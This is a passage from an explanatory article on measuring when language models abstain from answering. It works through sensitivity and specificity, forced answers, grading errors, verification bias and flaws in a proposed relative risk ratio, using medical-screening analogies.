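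The techniques mostly achieved abstention rates above 80%, but the rate fell by 19% on average for descendants. Some of the highest abstention rates came with low specificity. With worked examples in its prompt, the small model Gemma-2 2B refused 99.4% of questions about the banned concept and 97.6% of those about its descendants, but its specificity was 23.3%, so it also refused about three-quarters of the neighbouring questions. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o refused 99.7% of questions about the concept and 79.6% of those about its descendants, with a specificity of 94.6%.

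Fine-tuning methods, which change the model itself, worked better on descendants than prompting did. Vasisht and colleagues judged ordinary supervised fine-tuning to have the best balance between generalisation and specificity for single concepts, but it had the worst balance for combinations of concepts, where its specificity averaged only 47.7%. Narrow bans also caused more over-refusal than broad ones, so blocking one subtopic without affecting the rest is harder than blocking a whole topic.

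### Which label for which purpose

The first label suits someone about to deploy a particular model who wants to know how many of its errors the rule will stop. Of the three labels, Shen and Kejriwal use only this one in their two rates. A tester has to relabel the cases whenever the model changes.

The second label is the right one for testing whether systems notice that a question has no answer to find. It depends only on the question, so the same test set works for every model. Its weakness, shared with abstention recall, is that it gives no credit when a model abstains on an answerable question it would have gotten wrong. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that *AbstentionBench* has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable.

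The third label is for auditing a policy, where the accuracy of the withheld answer doesn't matter.

A rule that does well on one label may not do well on another. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) sorted questions for five open models into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those that have no answer. On Gemma 2 2B, average confidence, in standardised units, was 0.77 for the first group, −0.23 for the second and −0.05 for the third. Average confidence was much higher for correct answers, but differed little between wrong answers and unanswerable questions.

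Questions that real users posted on Reddit were harder still. About a quarter of the questions in that dataset rest on a false premise. On a balanced sample, the models' confidence separated sound questions from false-premise ones with a score between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were about equally confident on both kinds of question, so a rule that abstains when confidence falls below a threshold would fail to catch the false premises, even if it caught many ordinary errors.

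Wagner therefore sets two thresholds, one on a confidence score and one on an answerability score read from the model's internal activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, this rule let through 75% of correct answers while keeping both kinds of error within set limits, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. But the limits were loose (a wrong-answer rate of up to 50%), and the wording of the questions in the dataset was itself a strong clue to which were answerable, so the advantage may well be smaller elsewhere.

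### Lucky guesses

The first label has its own problem, because a model can be right by luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 two-choice questions and would guess blindly on the other 400. About 200 of those guesses would be right, so the model would get 800 questions right and 200 wrong, as in the running example.

Most people would want a rule under which the model answers everything it knows and withholds every guess. All 200 wrong answers are guesses, so risk specificity is 200 / 200 = 1.0. But the model also withholds 200 right answers, so risk sensitivity is 600 / 800 = 0.75. Under this label, each lucky guess counts as a needless abstention, and no rule can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones.

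With more options there are fewer lucky guesses. On four-choice questions the model gets about 100 of its 400 guesses right, and the same rule has a risk sensitivity of 600 / 700 = 0.857. In general, if a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among m options on the rest, the highest risk sensitivity that goes with a perfect risk specificity is

k / (k + (1 − k) / m)

With ten options and the same 600 known, it is 0.94. On open-ended questions, where a blind guess is almost never right, the limit nearly disappears.

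A rule can regain risk sensitivity by letting some guesses through, but this lowers its risk specificity. To match the running example's risk specificity of 0.60, it would let through 40% of the guesses. On two-choice questions, that means 80 wrong guesses and, on average, 80 lucky ones, for a risk sensitivity of (600 + 80) / 800 = 0.85, compared with 0.90 in the running example. A model that either knew the answer or guessed blindly could not be expected to match both of the example's scores on two-choice questions, but one with partial knowledge could, since its hunches would carry some information.

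Composite risk penalizes the ideal rule even more. On the two-choice questions, the ideal rule withholds every guess and makes 200 mistakes, all needless abstentions. A system with no rule also makes 200 mistakes, all wrong answers, so both score 20%. On four-choice questions, the rule lowers the score from 30% to 10%.

Two of Shen and Kejriwal's four benchmarks, PIQA and aNLI, offer only two options per question. A risk sensitivity of 0.80 could be close to the best possible on those benchmarks but would leave plenty of room for improvement on a ten-option test.

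A tester can reduce the problem by asking each question several times, with the options reshuffled, and counting the would-be answer as right only if the model picks the right option every time. On two-choice questions, a model that guesses at random has a one-in-eight chance of being right on all three of three independent attempts. Only 50 of the 400 guesses then count as right, and the ideal rule's risk sensitivity rises to 600 / 650 = 0.92. This method takes three times the computation, and it also counts the would-be answer as wrong when a model that usually gets the question right slips once.

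### Grading errors

All of this assumes that someone can correctly judge whether an answer is right. Medical reference standards have the same weakness. Yerushalmy found that expert readers disagreed with one another, and with their own earlier readings, about the same X-rays.

Suppose that the grader in the running example makes a mistake on 5% of the would-be answers, at random, so that some right answers get a "wrong" and some wrong ones get a "right". The expected counts are:

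| | Rule answers | Rule abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded right | 684 + 4 = 688 | 76 + 6 = 82 | 770 |
| Graded wrong | 76 + 36 = 112 | 114 + 4 = 118 | 230 |

In each cell, the first number is how many cases the grader classified correctly, and the second is how many belong in the other row but were misclassified into this one. Measured risk specificity is 118 / 230 = 0.51, down from the true 0.60. Measured risk sensitivity is 688 / 770 = 0.89, close to the true 0.90.

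Grading errors distort the group of wrong answers more than the group of right ones because right answers are much more common. A 5% grading error marks 40 of the 800 right answers as wrong. These make up a sixth of the answers graded wrong, and the rule had correctly let 36 of them through. Only 10 wrong answers are marked as right, and they have little effect among the 760 others in that group. The distortion is worse for a more accurate model. With a base error rate of 5% and the same true rates, 5% grading error lowers measured risk specificity to 0.35, making the rule look poor mainly because the model makes few errors.

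The wrist scanner for anaemia has the same problem. If the blood draw were wrong for a random 5% of people, the scanner's measured sensitivity would fall from 84.9% to about 62%, while its specificity would fall only from 98.3% to 97.7%. The screening analogy is exact here, except that the names are swapped, so risk specificity corresponds to the scanner's sensitivity and risk sensitivity to its specificity. In both settings, the errors mainly lower the rate whose denominator is the rarer group.

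Real graders don't err at random, and their errors can also make a rule look better than it is. The model might have low confidence in an oddly worded right answer that the grader also marks wrong. If the grader marked 40 right answers wrong, and all 40 were among the 80 right answers that the rule withheld, measured risk specificity would be 160 / 240 = 0.67 and measured risk sensitivity would be 720 / 760 = 0.95, both above their true values.

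Human graders don't settle which cases count as risky either. Thakur and colleagues had three people score 30 answers for accuracy and compared their scores with those of automatic judges. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges agreed with the people at 0.66, while the people agreed with each other at only 0.42. Thirty answers is a small sample, but the result doesn't suggest that a human grade is a gold standard.

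When replies are free text, an evaluator can also misjudge whether the model abstained. Vasisht and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and checking length, and were right on 93.8% of a hand-labelled sample. The automatic judge in *AbstentionBench* was right on 88%. Such errors move cases between the columns of the table instead of the rows, and pull both rates towards 0.5. If a judge misread a random 12% of replies in the running example, risk sensitivity would be affected more this time, with its measured value falling from 0.90 to 0.80, while measured risk specificity would fall from 0.60 to 0.58.

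A tester who knows the error rate can correct for random grading errors. In the example, the rule abstained on 200 questions, and the grader marked 118 of the withheld answers wrong. At a 5% error rate, the true number of wrong answers is (118 − 0.05 × 200) / 0.90 = 120. The same calculation for the 800 answered questions gives (112 − 0.05 × 800) / 0.90 = 80, and risk specificity is back at 120 / 200 = 0.60. The 5% has to come from a more carefully graded sample of both withheld and given answers, because the correction fails if the grader is worse on one group than the other.

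## Finding out what the model would have answered

Both rates in the running example depend on knowing that 80 of the 200 withheld answers were right and 120 were wrong. The example supplied those numbers, but with a real system someone has to find them, and a grader can only mark an answer that exists. How hard this is depends mostly on whether the abstention rule is applied outside the model or the model itself writes "I don't know".

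### Answers that a filter withholds

An image classifier gives every picture a label. If a separate filter then hides the low-confidence labels, a tester can still see them just by saving every label before the filter runs.

The same approach works for a language model if the system drafts an answer first and then decides whether to show it, as in the idealised workflow that Wen and colleagues propose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, built such a rule for a set of small open models. The model must answer every question. It is then given the question and its own answer in a new chat and asked whether the answer is correct. The system shows the answer only if the resulting probability, after a correction fitted to graded questions, exceeds a threshold. Because every withheld answer is saved, the two rates can be calculated by grading the answers and counting the results.

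Logging doesn't work for cases that a filter rejects before they reach the predictor, because the predictor never produces an answer to log. The log also has to record the final answer the user would have received, which may differ from the first draft if the system searches the web or tries again when its confidence is low.

An outsider usually can't see the log. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, imagine a company that offers an image-labelling service in two versions, a free one that sometimes abstains and a paid one that never does. A customer on the free version wants to know how good the paid one is, but can't see the labels that the free version withholds. Choe and colleagues treat these labels as missing data and define a "counterfactual score", the classifier's expected performance if it had not been allowed to abstain. If the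 score is accuracy, this is 1 minus the base error rate, the figure needed to complete the four-cell table.

### Answers that a model never writes

When a chatbot replies "I don't know", it generates that reply in place of an answer, so there may be no withheld answer to recover. A tester can only approximate what the chatbot would have answered.

The most direct way to find out is to ask again and forbid abstention. Moon's prompt for this begins "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure." One model, OLMo 3 7B, had abstained on 483 of 500 trivia questions when told to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and to abstain if its chance of being right was below 50%. When forced to answer those 483 questions, it was right 32% of the time, so about 155 of the abstentions look needless. Even if all 17 answers it originally gave were right, its risk sensitivity would be only 17 / (17 +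 155) = 0.10.

Forcing doesn't always produce an answer. On a separate set of 3,000 questions, the same model still abstained on 28 and hit the length limit on 432, so 15% had no usable forced answer. When a question has only a few options, a forced guess may also be right by luck.

A tester can leave the instructions unchanged, ask each question several times, and grade whatever answers appear. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce an abstention on one try and an answer on the next. Moon drew five replies to each of 100 questions from four models. OLMo 3 7B answered at least once and abstained at least once on 55 of the questions. The other three models did so on 18 to 33.

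This method gives no information about the questions on which a model always abstains, which may well be the ones it knows least about. Choe and colleagues show that if a classifier is certain to abstain on some kind of case, no amount of data on its other answers can reveal its counterfactual score, because its hidden answers could be arbitrarily bad. When every case has some chance of an answer, an evaluator can estimate the score by giving extra weight to answers on the cases that the classifier seldom answers. If it answers one kind of case one time in ten, for example, each of those answers counts ten times. Choe and colleagues argue that for safety-critical uses, a policy may have to guarantee that every case has some chance of an answer.

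Their method also assumes that, on any given case, the decision to abstain is independent of whether the hidden answer is right. That holds for a classifier that would give the same label every time. But a language model may reach a different answer on each try, and it could be more likely to abstain on the tries where its reasoning went wrong. The answers from the other tries would then be right more often than the ones it withheld.

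The last method is to force answers on a random sample of the abstentions and scale up. This saves little computation but a lot of grading, which matters when each answer needs an expert. Suppose a tester picks 50 of the 200 abstentions at random, forces an answer to each, and finds 20 right. That is 40% of the sample, so about 0.40 × 200 = 80 of all the abstentions were needless and the other 120 were justified. The user also received 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so:

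risk specificity = 120 / (120 + 80) = 0.60

risk sensitivity = 720 / (720 + 80) = 0.90

A sample of 50 leaves some sampling error, but a sample that isn't random is a bigger problem. A tester might save effort by grading only the abstentions where users pressed for a best guess and got one. People probably press more often when they think the model ought to know, so that group would contain too many right answers.

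### Why a forced answer may differ from the withheld one

Forbidding abstention changes the prompt, which can change the answer. A model that has to answer may guess immediately where it would otherwise have worked through the problem. It may also finish a line of reasoning it would otherwise have dropped, and get the question right.

A tester can compare a model's forced answers with the answers it chose to give only on questions that it answers under both prompts. Moon graded both answers on those questions. Averaged over the 12 main models, which were saved versions from different stages of training, replacing the given answers with forced ones changed the number of right answers by at most 3 per 1,000 questions. The change was larger for individual models. For the larger OLMo 3.1 32B, it added about 43 right answers per 1,000 questions, although the model had chosen to answer only about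 a third of them. On that third, its forced answers were therefore right about 13 percentage points more often than the answers it chose to give.

Differences like this can change a study's conclusions. Moon tested whether the models chose their abstentions worse than a simple rule based on confidence scores, by comparing how many right answers were withheld over the same number of abstentions. When Moon graded forced answers, the models withheld 6.8 more right answers per 100 abstentions than the rule would have. The gap fell to 1.3 when Moon kept only the questions on which a model gave the same answer with no rule stated as with abstention forbidden. It rose to 14.8 when Moon graded the models' actual answers wherever they had given one.

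A tester can apply the same standard to every case by forcing an answer to all 1,000 questions, including the 800 that the system answered, and using only the forced answers to decide which cases count as right or wrong. The two rates would then describe the model's decisions well but would not exactly describe the text that users received, so the tester should also report how accurate the system's original answers were.

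### Counting every abstention as an error

Some evaluations skip all of this and treat an abstention as proof that the model didn't know. In the running example, this shortcut moves the 80 needless abstentions into the group of would-be errors:

| | True value | Every abstention counted as a would-be error |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be right answers | 800 | 720 |
| Would-be wrong answers | 200 | 280 |
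| Risk specificity | 120 / 200 = 0.60 | 200 / 280 = 0.71 |
| Risk sensitivity | 720 / 800 = 0.90 | 720 / 720 = 1.0 |

The shortcut gives every system that answers at least one question correctly a risk sensitivity of 1.0, because it counts no abstention as needless. OLMo 3 7B would get 1.0 on the 500 trivia questions, where the estimate from forced answers is at most 0.10. Under the shortcut, a system can also raise its apparent risk specificity by abstaining more. If the rule in the running example withheld another 200 right answers, its apparent risk specificity would rise to 400 / 480 = 0.83, even though it prevented no more errors.

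A well-known benchmark reports nearly the same quantity under another name. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test models' factual knowledge without letting them look anything up, and the prompt says that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A grading model sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

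incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

In the running example, with no partially correct answers, it is 80 / 280 = 0.29, which is 1 minus the shortcut's risk specificity. The true share of would-be errors that reached the user is 80 / 200 = 0.40.

Jackson and colleagues explain the rate as the likelihood of an incorrect answer when the model doesn't know the right one. That reading is correct only if the model would have got every withheld question wrong. If some of the withheld answers were right, the denominator is too large and the rate is too low, so it is best read as a minimum. (Partially correct answers, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8, enlarge the denominator too, so a model can also lower its rate by being vague.)

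The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the same formula. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the highest net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones), at 54. Carbon's hallucination rate and net score imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and that the other 37% or so were partially correct or not attempted. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were incorrect and its hallucination rate was about 69%.

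Fable clearly guessed more, but the hallucination rate doesn't show how many right answers Carbon withheld. If made to answer every question, Carbon might have got all the ones it had withheld wrong. Or it might have matched Fable's 68%, which would mean that it withheld about 9 right answers per 100 questions and that its risk sensitivity was about 59 / 68 = 0.87. Its hallucination rate would be 11% in both cases.

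The hallucination rate also differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lower ones, and an accuracy of 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly (26% of the 84% it didn't get right), so more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

An advantage of the measure is that anyone can calculate it from four counts, without forcing answers or assuming what a model might have said. It also comes close to the true share of errors let through if the questions are so hard that few withheld answers would have been right. That condition was more plausible at launch, when no model scored above 39% for accuracy, than it is now.

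### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have the same gap in their data when only some patients get the definitive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

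In the example of the wrist scanner for anaemia, suppose everyone with a positive scan has the blood draw, but only a random ninth of those with a negative scan do. The researchers would then draw blood from all 101 true positives and all 15 false positives, but on average from only 2 of the 18 people whose anaemia the scan missed and 96 of the 866 it correctly cleared. If they left out everyone else, sensitivity would appear to be 101 / 103 = 98.1% instead of 84.9%, and specificity 96 / 111 = 86.5% instead of 98.3%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern, with sensitivity too high and specificity too low, when only positive cases get the definitive test.

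An abstention study is biased in the same direction when answering is treated as the positive result. A tester who forced answers on 50 of the 200 abstentions and left out the other 150 would count 740 questions the model would get right and 110 it would get wrong. Risk sensitivity would be 720 / 740 = 0.97 and risk specificity would be 30 / 110 = 0.27.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. The correction takes the proportions of diseased and healthy people among verified patients with a given test result and applies them to unverified patients with the same result. Multiplying the 2 and the 96 by nine restores the scanner's true figures, and multiplying the 20 right answers by four gave the 80 needless abstentions. The correction assumes that, among patients with the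 same test result, those who get the definitive test are in effect a random sample. It fails if, among patients with negative results, doctors refer those who look most ill for the definitive test.

The corrected sensitivity can also be unreliable when a test misses few cases. The scanner missed 18, and the random ninth would contain 2 of them on average. If it happened to contain none, the corrected sensitivity would be 100%, and if it contained 4, it would be 74%.

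Sometimes researchers use a second, weaker reference test for patients who don't get the first. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten the elbow had an X-ray, while most of those who could had only a follow-up phone call. But 181 patients who could straighten it had an X-ray anyway, and a correction based on them brought the negative predictive value below the 97% the researchers wanted. Forced answers similarly act as a second reference test, because the tester grades the original answer on some questions and a substitute on others. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting the results separately for each reference test.

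The comparison with a biopsy is limited because a tumour is there or not regardless of whether anyone looks. If a model goes straight to "I don't know", the forced answer exists only because the tester asked for it.

### What counts as an abstention

Before looking for withheld answers, a tester has to decide which replies are abstentions, and the method used can greatly change the count. Moon used two methods. A language model grader judged whether each reply as a whole attempted an answer, while a simple phrase rule checked the first sentence for wording such as "I don't know" or "not sure". For RL-Zero General, a reasoning model from the OLMo 3 family, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase rule counted 1%.

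Moon did not resolve that difference, which may arise partly because the model never marked the end of its reasoning. Both methods therefore had to work from the whole transcript, and a rule that checks only the first sentence would miss an admission of ignorance near the end.

The problem extended beyond one model. Across the 12 main models, the grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions under the same instructions, and more than a third of those had no such phrase in the first sentence. Moon labelled 60 replies on which the two methods disagreed, settling the labels with the help of a second rater, an AI. The grader matched those labels on 86.7% of the replies, and the phrase rule matched them on 10%. This is strong evidence against using the phrase rule to judge content, although the rule may still suit a tester who only wants to know whether a model openly says it is abstaining.

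The choice between the grader and the phrase rule affects both rates. In a test of OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 questions, the grader classified 143 replies as abstentions that the phrase rule classified as answers. The model's forced answers to those 143 questions were right 18% of the time. About 117 would-be errors therefore count as withheld under the grader's coding and as delivered to the user under the phrase rule's.

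Unfinished replies cause a similar problem. OLMo 3 Think, another reasoning model, seemed to abstain on 35 of 100 questions, but about half of those replies ran out of space before the reasoning ended. A user would receive no answer in either case, but only a real abstention is evidence of the model's judgement.

Partial abstentions, where a model says it doesn't know but guesses anyway, are harder to classify. When calculating the two rates, it seems most sensible to count such a reply as an answer if a user could act on it. A tester who counts it as an abstention instead doesn't need to force the model to answer, because the reply already includes its guess.

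Suppose 40 of the 200 abstentions in the running example were hedged guesses of this sort, 16 of them right and 24 wrong. If the tester counted these 40 guesses as answers, risk specificity would fall from 0.60 to 96 / 200 = 0.48 and risk sensitivity would rise from 0.90 to 736 / 800 = 0.92, with no change in the model or its replies.

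## From the two rates to the errors a user meets

A user of the system in the running example gets either an answer, which may be wrong, or an abstention, which may have replaced a right answer. One of the two rates is measured only on the 200 would-be wrong answers, and the other only on the would-be right ones. The user doesn't know which group a case belongs to, so neither rate gives the probability that an answer is wrong or that an abstention replaced a right answer. Combining the two rates with the base error rate gives both probabilities.

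### Turning the rates round

The calculation is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a test result given a condition into the probability of the condition given the result. Let b be the base error rate. The system gives a wrong answer when the model would be wrong, which has probability b, and the rule lets the answer through, which has probability 1 − risk specificity. It gives a right answer with probability (1 − b) × risk sensitivity. Selective risk is the first of these as a share of the two together:

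selective risk = b × (1 − risk specificity) / [b × (1 − risk specificity) + (1 − b) × risk sensitivity]

In the running example, this is 0.20 × 0.40 / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%, which matches the direct count of 80 wrong answers among 800.

The share of abstentions that are needless comes from the same steps:

needless share = (1 − b) × (1 − risk sensitivity) / [(1 − b) × (1 − risk sensitivity) + b × risk specificity]

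For this system, the share of abstentions that withhold a right answer is 0.80 × 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%, although its risk sensitivity of 0.90 means that it withholds only 10% of its right answers. The percentages differ because the same 80 questions are divided by 200 abstentions in the first case and by 800 would-be right answers in the second.

### How much depends on the base error rate

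Now keep the two rates at 0.90 and 0.60 and change only how often the model would be wrong. Per 1,000 questions:

| Base error rate | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Selective risk | Needless share of abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 4 | 99 | 6 | 0.4% | 94% |
| 5% | 855 | 20 | 95 | 30 | 2.3% | 76% |
| 20% | 720 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 10% | 40% |
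| 50% | 450 | 200 | 50 | 300 | 31% | 14% |

If a supplier published only the two rates, a buyer could not tell whether 2% or 31% of the system's answers are wrong. With risk sensitivity still at 0.90, the rule would have to catch 90% of the 50% model's errors, instead of 60%, to match the 10% selective risk in the running example.

The last column moves the other way, so most abstentions by a model with a low base error rate are needless. At a base error rate of 5%, the rule withholds 95 right answers to stop 30 wrong ones, or about three for every error. At 50%, it stops six errors for each right answer it withholds. With these two rates, more than half of all abstentions are needless when the base error rate is below one in seven, or about 14%.

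This affects whether a user should press for a best guess after an "I don't know". If the model then gives the answer it withheld, the guess would be right about three times in four with the 5% model, but only one time in seven with the 50% model.

One system can have both kinds of user. Suppose half of a chatbot's questions are about well-known history, where its base error rate is 5%, and half are about local planning law, where it is 50%. If the two rates are the same in both subjects, selective risk is 220 / 1,525, or 14%, over all the questions, but 2.3% for the history questions and 31% for the planning questions.

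Holding the rates fixed is a simplification, because a change of model or subject may well change the rates too.

### Predictive values in screening

Doctors know this effect from screening for rare diseases. If we treat a wrong answer as the disease and an abstention as a positive test result, the needless share is 1 minus the positive predictive value, and selective risk is 1 minus the negative predictive value. When the disease is rare, most positive results are false alarms and nearly all negative results are correct.

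The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes a trial of SimpleScreen CRC, a blood test for colorectal cancer. The trial included 27,010 people without symptoms. All of them had a colonoscopy as the reference test, whatever their blood result, so verification bias doesn't affect its figures. Of these people, 72 had cancer, a prevalence of 0.27%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
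|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test positive | 57 | 2,386 | 2,443 |
| Blood test negative | 15 | 24,552 | 24,567 |
| Total | 72 | 26,938 | 27,010 |

The test found 57 of the 72 cancers, a sensitivity of 79.2%, and correctly cleared 91.1% of the people without cancer. Yet only 57 of the 2,443 people who tested positive, or 2.3%, had cancer. Another 321 had advanced precancerous growths, which are also worth finding, and counting them raises the figure to 15.5%. A negative result was far more reliable, since only about one in 1,600 people who tested negative had cancer.

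The trial has only one prevalence. Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026) show the effect of changing it in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, using an algorithm for detecting a tendency to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in heart tracings that appear normal. In a group of patients of whom 8.4% had the condition, its published sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 79.5%, so 26% of positive results would be correct. Among 50-year-olds in general, where the prevalence is about 0.5%, the same two rates give 4 true positives and 204 false ones per 1,000 people, so only 1.9% of positives would be correct.

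Haverkamp and colleagues point out that the 8.4% came from a deliberately enriched sample, which is sensible for developing an algorithm but not typical of the people a family doctor sees. Benchmarks for language models are enriched in the same way when their designers pick hard questions. If an evaluator tested the rule on questions with a 50% base error rate, 14% of its abstentions would be needless, but that share would rise to 76% for users whose ordinary questions had a 5% base error rate, even if risk sensitivity and risk specificity stayed the same.

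A better blood test doesn't change how common cancer is in the population, but a better model lowers the base error rate, which depends on the model as well as the questions. As errors become rarer, abstentions become less reliable as warnings, even if the rule abstains on the same fractions of right and wrong answers as before.

### A factor that doesn't depend on the base error rate

Medical statisticians separate a test's performance from prevalence by working in odds. The odds of an error are the number of wrong cases divided by the number of right ones, so a base error rate of 20% gives odds of 200 / 800 = 0.25. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies those odds. Likelihood ratios don't change with prevalence, according to the StatPearls article on diagnostic accuracy.

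For an abstention rule, the two factors are:

- after an answer, (1 − risk specificity) / risk sensitivity = 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44;
- after an abstention, risk specificity / (1 − risk sensitivity) = 0.60 / 0.10 = 6.

An abstention therefore multiplies the odds of error in the withheld answer by 6, whatever the model. For the 20% model, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which means 60% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. For the 5% model, they rise from 50 / 950 = 0.053 to 0.32, or 24% wrong. Haverkamp and colleagues give a rough scale for diagnostic tests, on which a factor between 5 and 10 is moderate evidence of disease. A factor of 6 is enough to make an error likely if errors were already fairly common, but not if they were rare.

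### The relative risk ratio

Shen and Kejriwal also propose a single number that starts from the rule's decision, the relative risk ratio or RRR:

RRR = P(would-be answer wrong | answered) / P(would-be answer right | abstained)

This is selective risk divided by the needless share. In the running example it is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. Their 2024 paper marks lower values as better, and both papers interpret a value significantly below 1 as evidence that the rule makes composite risk significantly lower when it answers than when it abstains.

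For the RRR they cite the StatPearls entry *Relative Risk*, by Tenny and Hoffman, but that entry defines a different quantity. Relative risk is the probability of an event among people with some exposure, divided by the probability of *the same event* among people without the exposure. In one of the entry's examples, 14 of 56 people who took a new medicine had an upset stomach, as did 2 of 85 people who didn't take it. The relative risk is 25% over 2.4%, so people who took the medicine were more than ten times as likely to have an upset stomach. A relative risk of 1 would mean the exposure made no difference.

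The RRR compares different events, with wrong answers in the numerator and right answers in the denominator. The same calculation for the medicine would divide the 25% of users who had an upset stomach by the 98% of non-users who did not. The result is 0.26, and anyone who read that as a relative risk would conclude that the medicine protects the stomach.

More charitably, the RRR can be read as a true relative risk if the event is defined as the rule making a mistake, either by answering wrongly or by withholding a right answer. The RRR then compares how often the rule is mistaken when it answers with how often it is mistaken when it abstains. In the running example, a value of 0.25 means that answers are mistaken a quarter as often as abstentions are. But both rates describe the same rule, so the ratio can be low because its answers are good or because its abstentions are bad.

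### Why a random rule scores below 1

The results from here on follow from the formula by arithmetic and are not Shen and Kejriwal's. Readers can check each one against the counts.

Take a rule that abstains at random, on any fraction of the questions between none and all. Its decision is independent of whether the would-be answer is right. The error rate among its answers is therefore the same as among all questions:

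P(wrong | answered) = P(wrong) = b

By the same independence, the share of right answers among its abstentions is the model's overall accuracy:

P(right | abstained) = P(right) = 1 − b

Dividing one by the other gives

RRR of a random rule = b / (1 − b)

This is below 1 whenever the model is right more often than wrong (b < 0.5). At a base error rate of 20% it is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and at 5% it is about 0.05. With enough questions, a random rule's difference from 1 will also be statistically significant, as it was for the coin-flip baseline in Shen and Kejriwal's experiments. So an RRR below 1 is not evidence that a rule can tell right answers from wrong ones.

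The random rule's score at 20% is also the running example's score, even though the running example catches 60% of errors and withholds only 10% of right answers. To see why, write the RRR in counts:

RRR = (wrong answers given / right answers withheld) × (abstentions / answers)

For the running example, this is (80 / 80) × (200 / 800) = 0.25. The rule abstains on 200 questions, the same number the model would get wrong. Whenever these two counts match, there are as many missed errors as needless abstentions, so the first factor is 1 and the second is b / (1 − b). A much better rule that caught 190 of the 200 errors and withheld only 10 right answers would have a selective risk of 1.25%, but its RRR would still be (10 / 10) × (200 / 800) = 0.25.

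With a little more algebra, the same result follows for every rule that does better than chance. Such a rule has a lower RRR than a random one only if it abstains on more questions than the model would get wrong, and a higher RRR if it abstains on fewer. Comparing a rule's RRR with the random value therefore shows only whether the rule abstains more or less often than the model errs, which we could find by counting abstentions and errors.

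### Rules in the wrong order

An example with four abstention rules shows how this affects a comparison. All four apply to the same model, which would answer 800 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly if it never abstained. The random rule here abstains on a fifth of the questions.

| Rule | Risk sensitivity | Risk specificity | Selective risk | Needless share of abstentions | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
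| Better rule | 0.98 | 0.60 | 9.3% | 12% | 0.79 |
| Running example | 0.90 | 0.60 | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Worse rule | 0.70 | 0.60 | 12.5% | 67% | 0.19 |
| Random rule | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

The first three rules stop the same 120 errors and let the same 80 through. They differ only in how many right answers they withhold, which is 16 for the first, 80 for the second and 240 for the third. The first rule is therefore better than the third, however harmful an error is, but the third has the best RRR in the table and the first has the worst.

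The ratio rises because the better rule lowers the denominator much more than the numerator. Going from the running example to the better rule cuts selective risk, the numerator, from 10% to 9.3%, and cuts the needless share, the denominator, from 40% to 12%.

A developer who tuned a rule to minimise the RRR could make the rule worse by having it withhold more right answers. Suppose the rule always withholds the same 120 wrong answers, and the developer can choose how many right answers it withholds. The RRR is lowest, at about 0.19, when the rule withholds around 226 right answers, which gives a risk sensitivity of about 0.72. As that number falls towards zero, the RRR rises without limit. At zero the RRR is undefined because the formula divides by zero, and for a perfect rule, which withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, the formula gives 0 / 0.

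The base error rate distorts the score further. With the two rates fixed at 0.90 and 0.60, the RRR is 0.03 for the 5% model, 0.25 for the 20% model and 2.15 for the 50% model. Under the proposed reading, 2.15 would mean that the rule fails on the weakest model, even though its abstentions are most often justified there. A random rule would score 1 on that model and so appear better.

### The conventional relative risk of an error

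The repair is to do what the StatPearls entry does and keep the same event in both places:

relative risk of error = P(would-be answer wrong | answered) / P(would-be answer wrong | abstained)

A lower value means that errors are more concentrated among the rule's abstentions. A random rule scores 1 at any base error rate, because its answers and abstentions contain the same proportion of errors.

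| Rule | Wrong among answers | Wrong among abstentions | Relative risk of error | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better rule | 9.3% | 88% | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Running example | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Worse rule | 12.5% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Random rule | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.25 |

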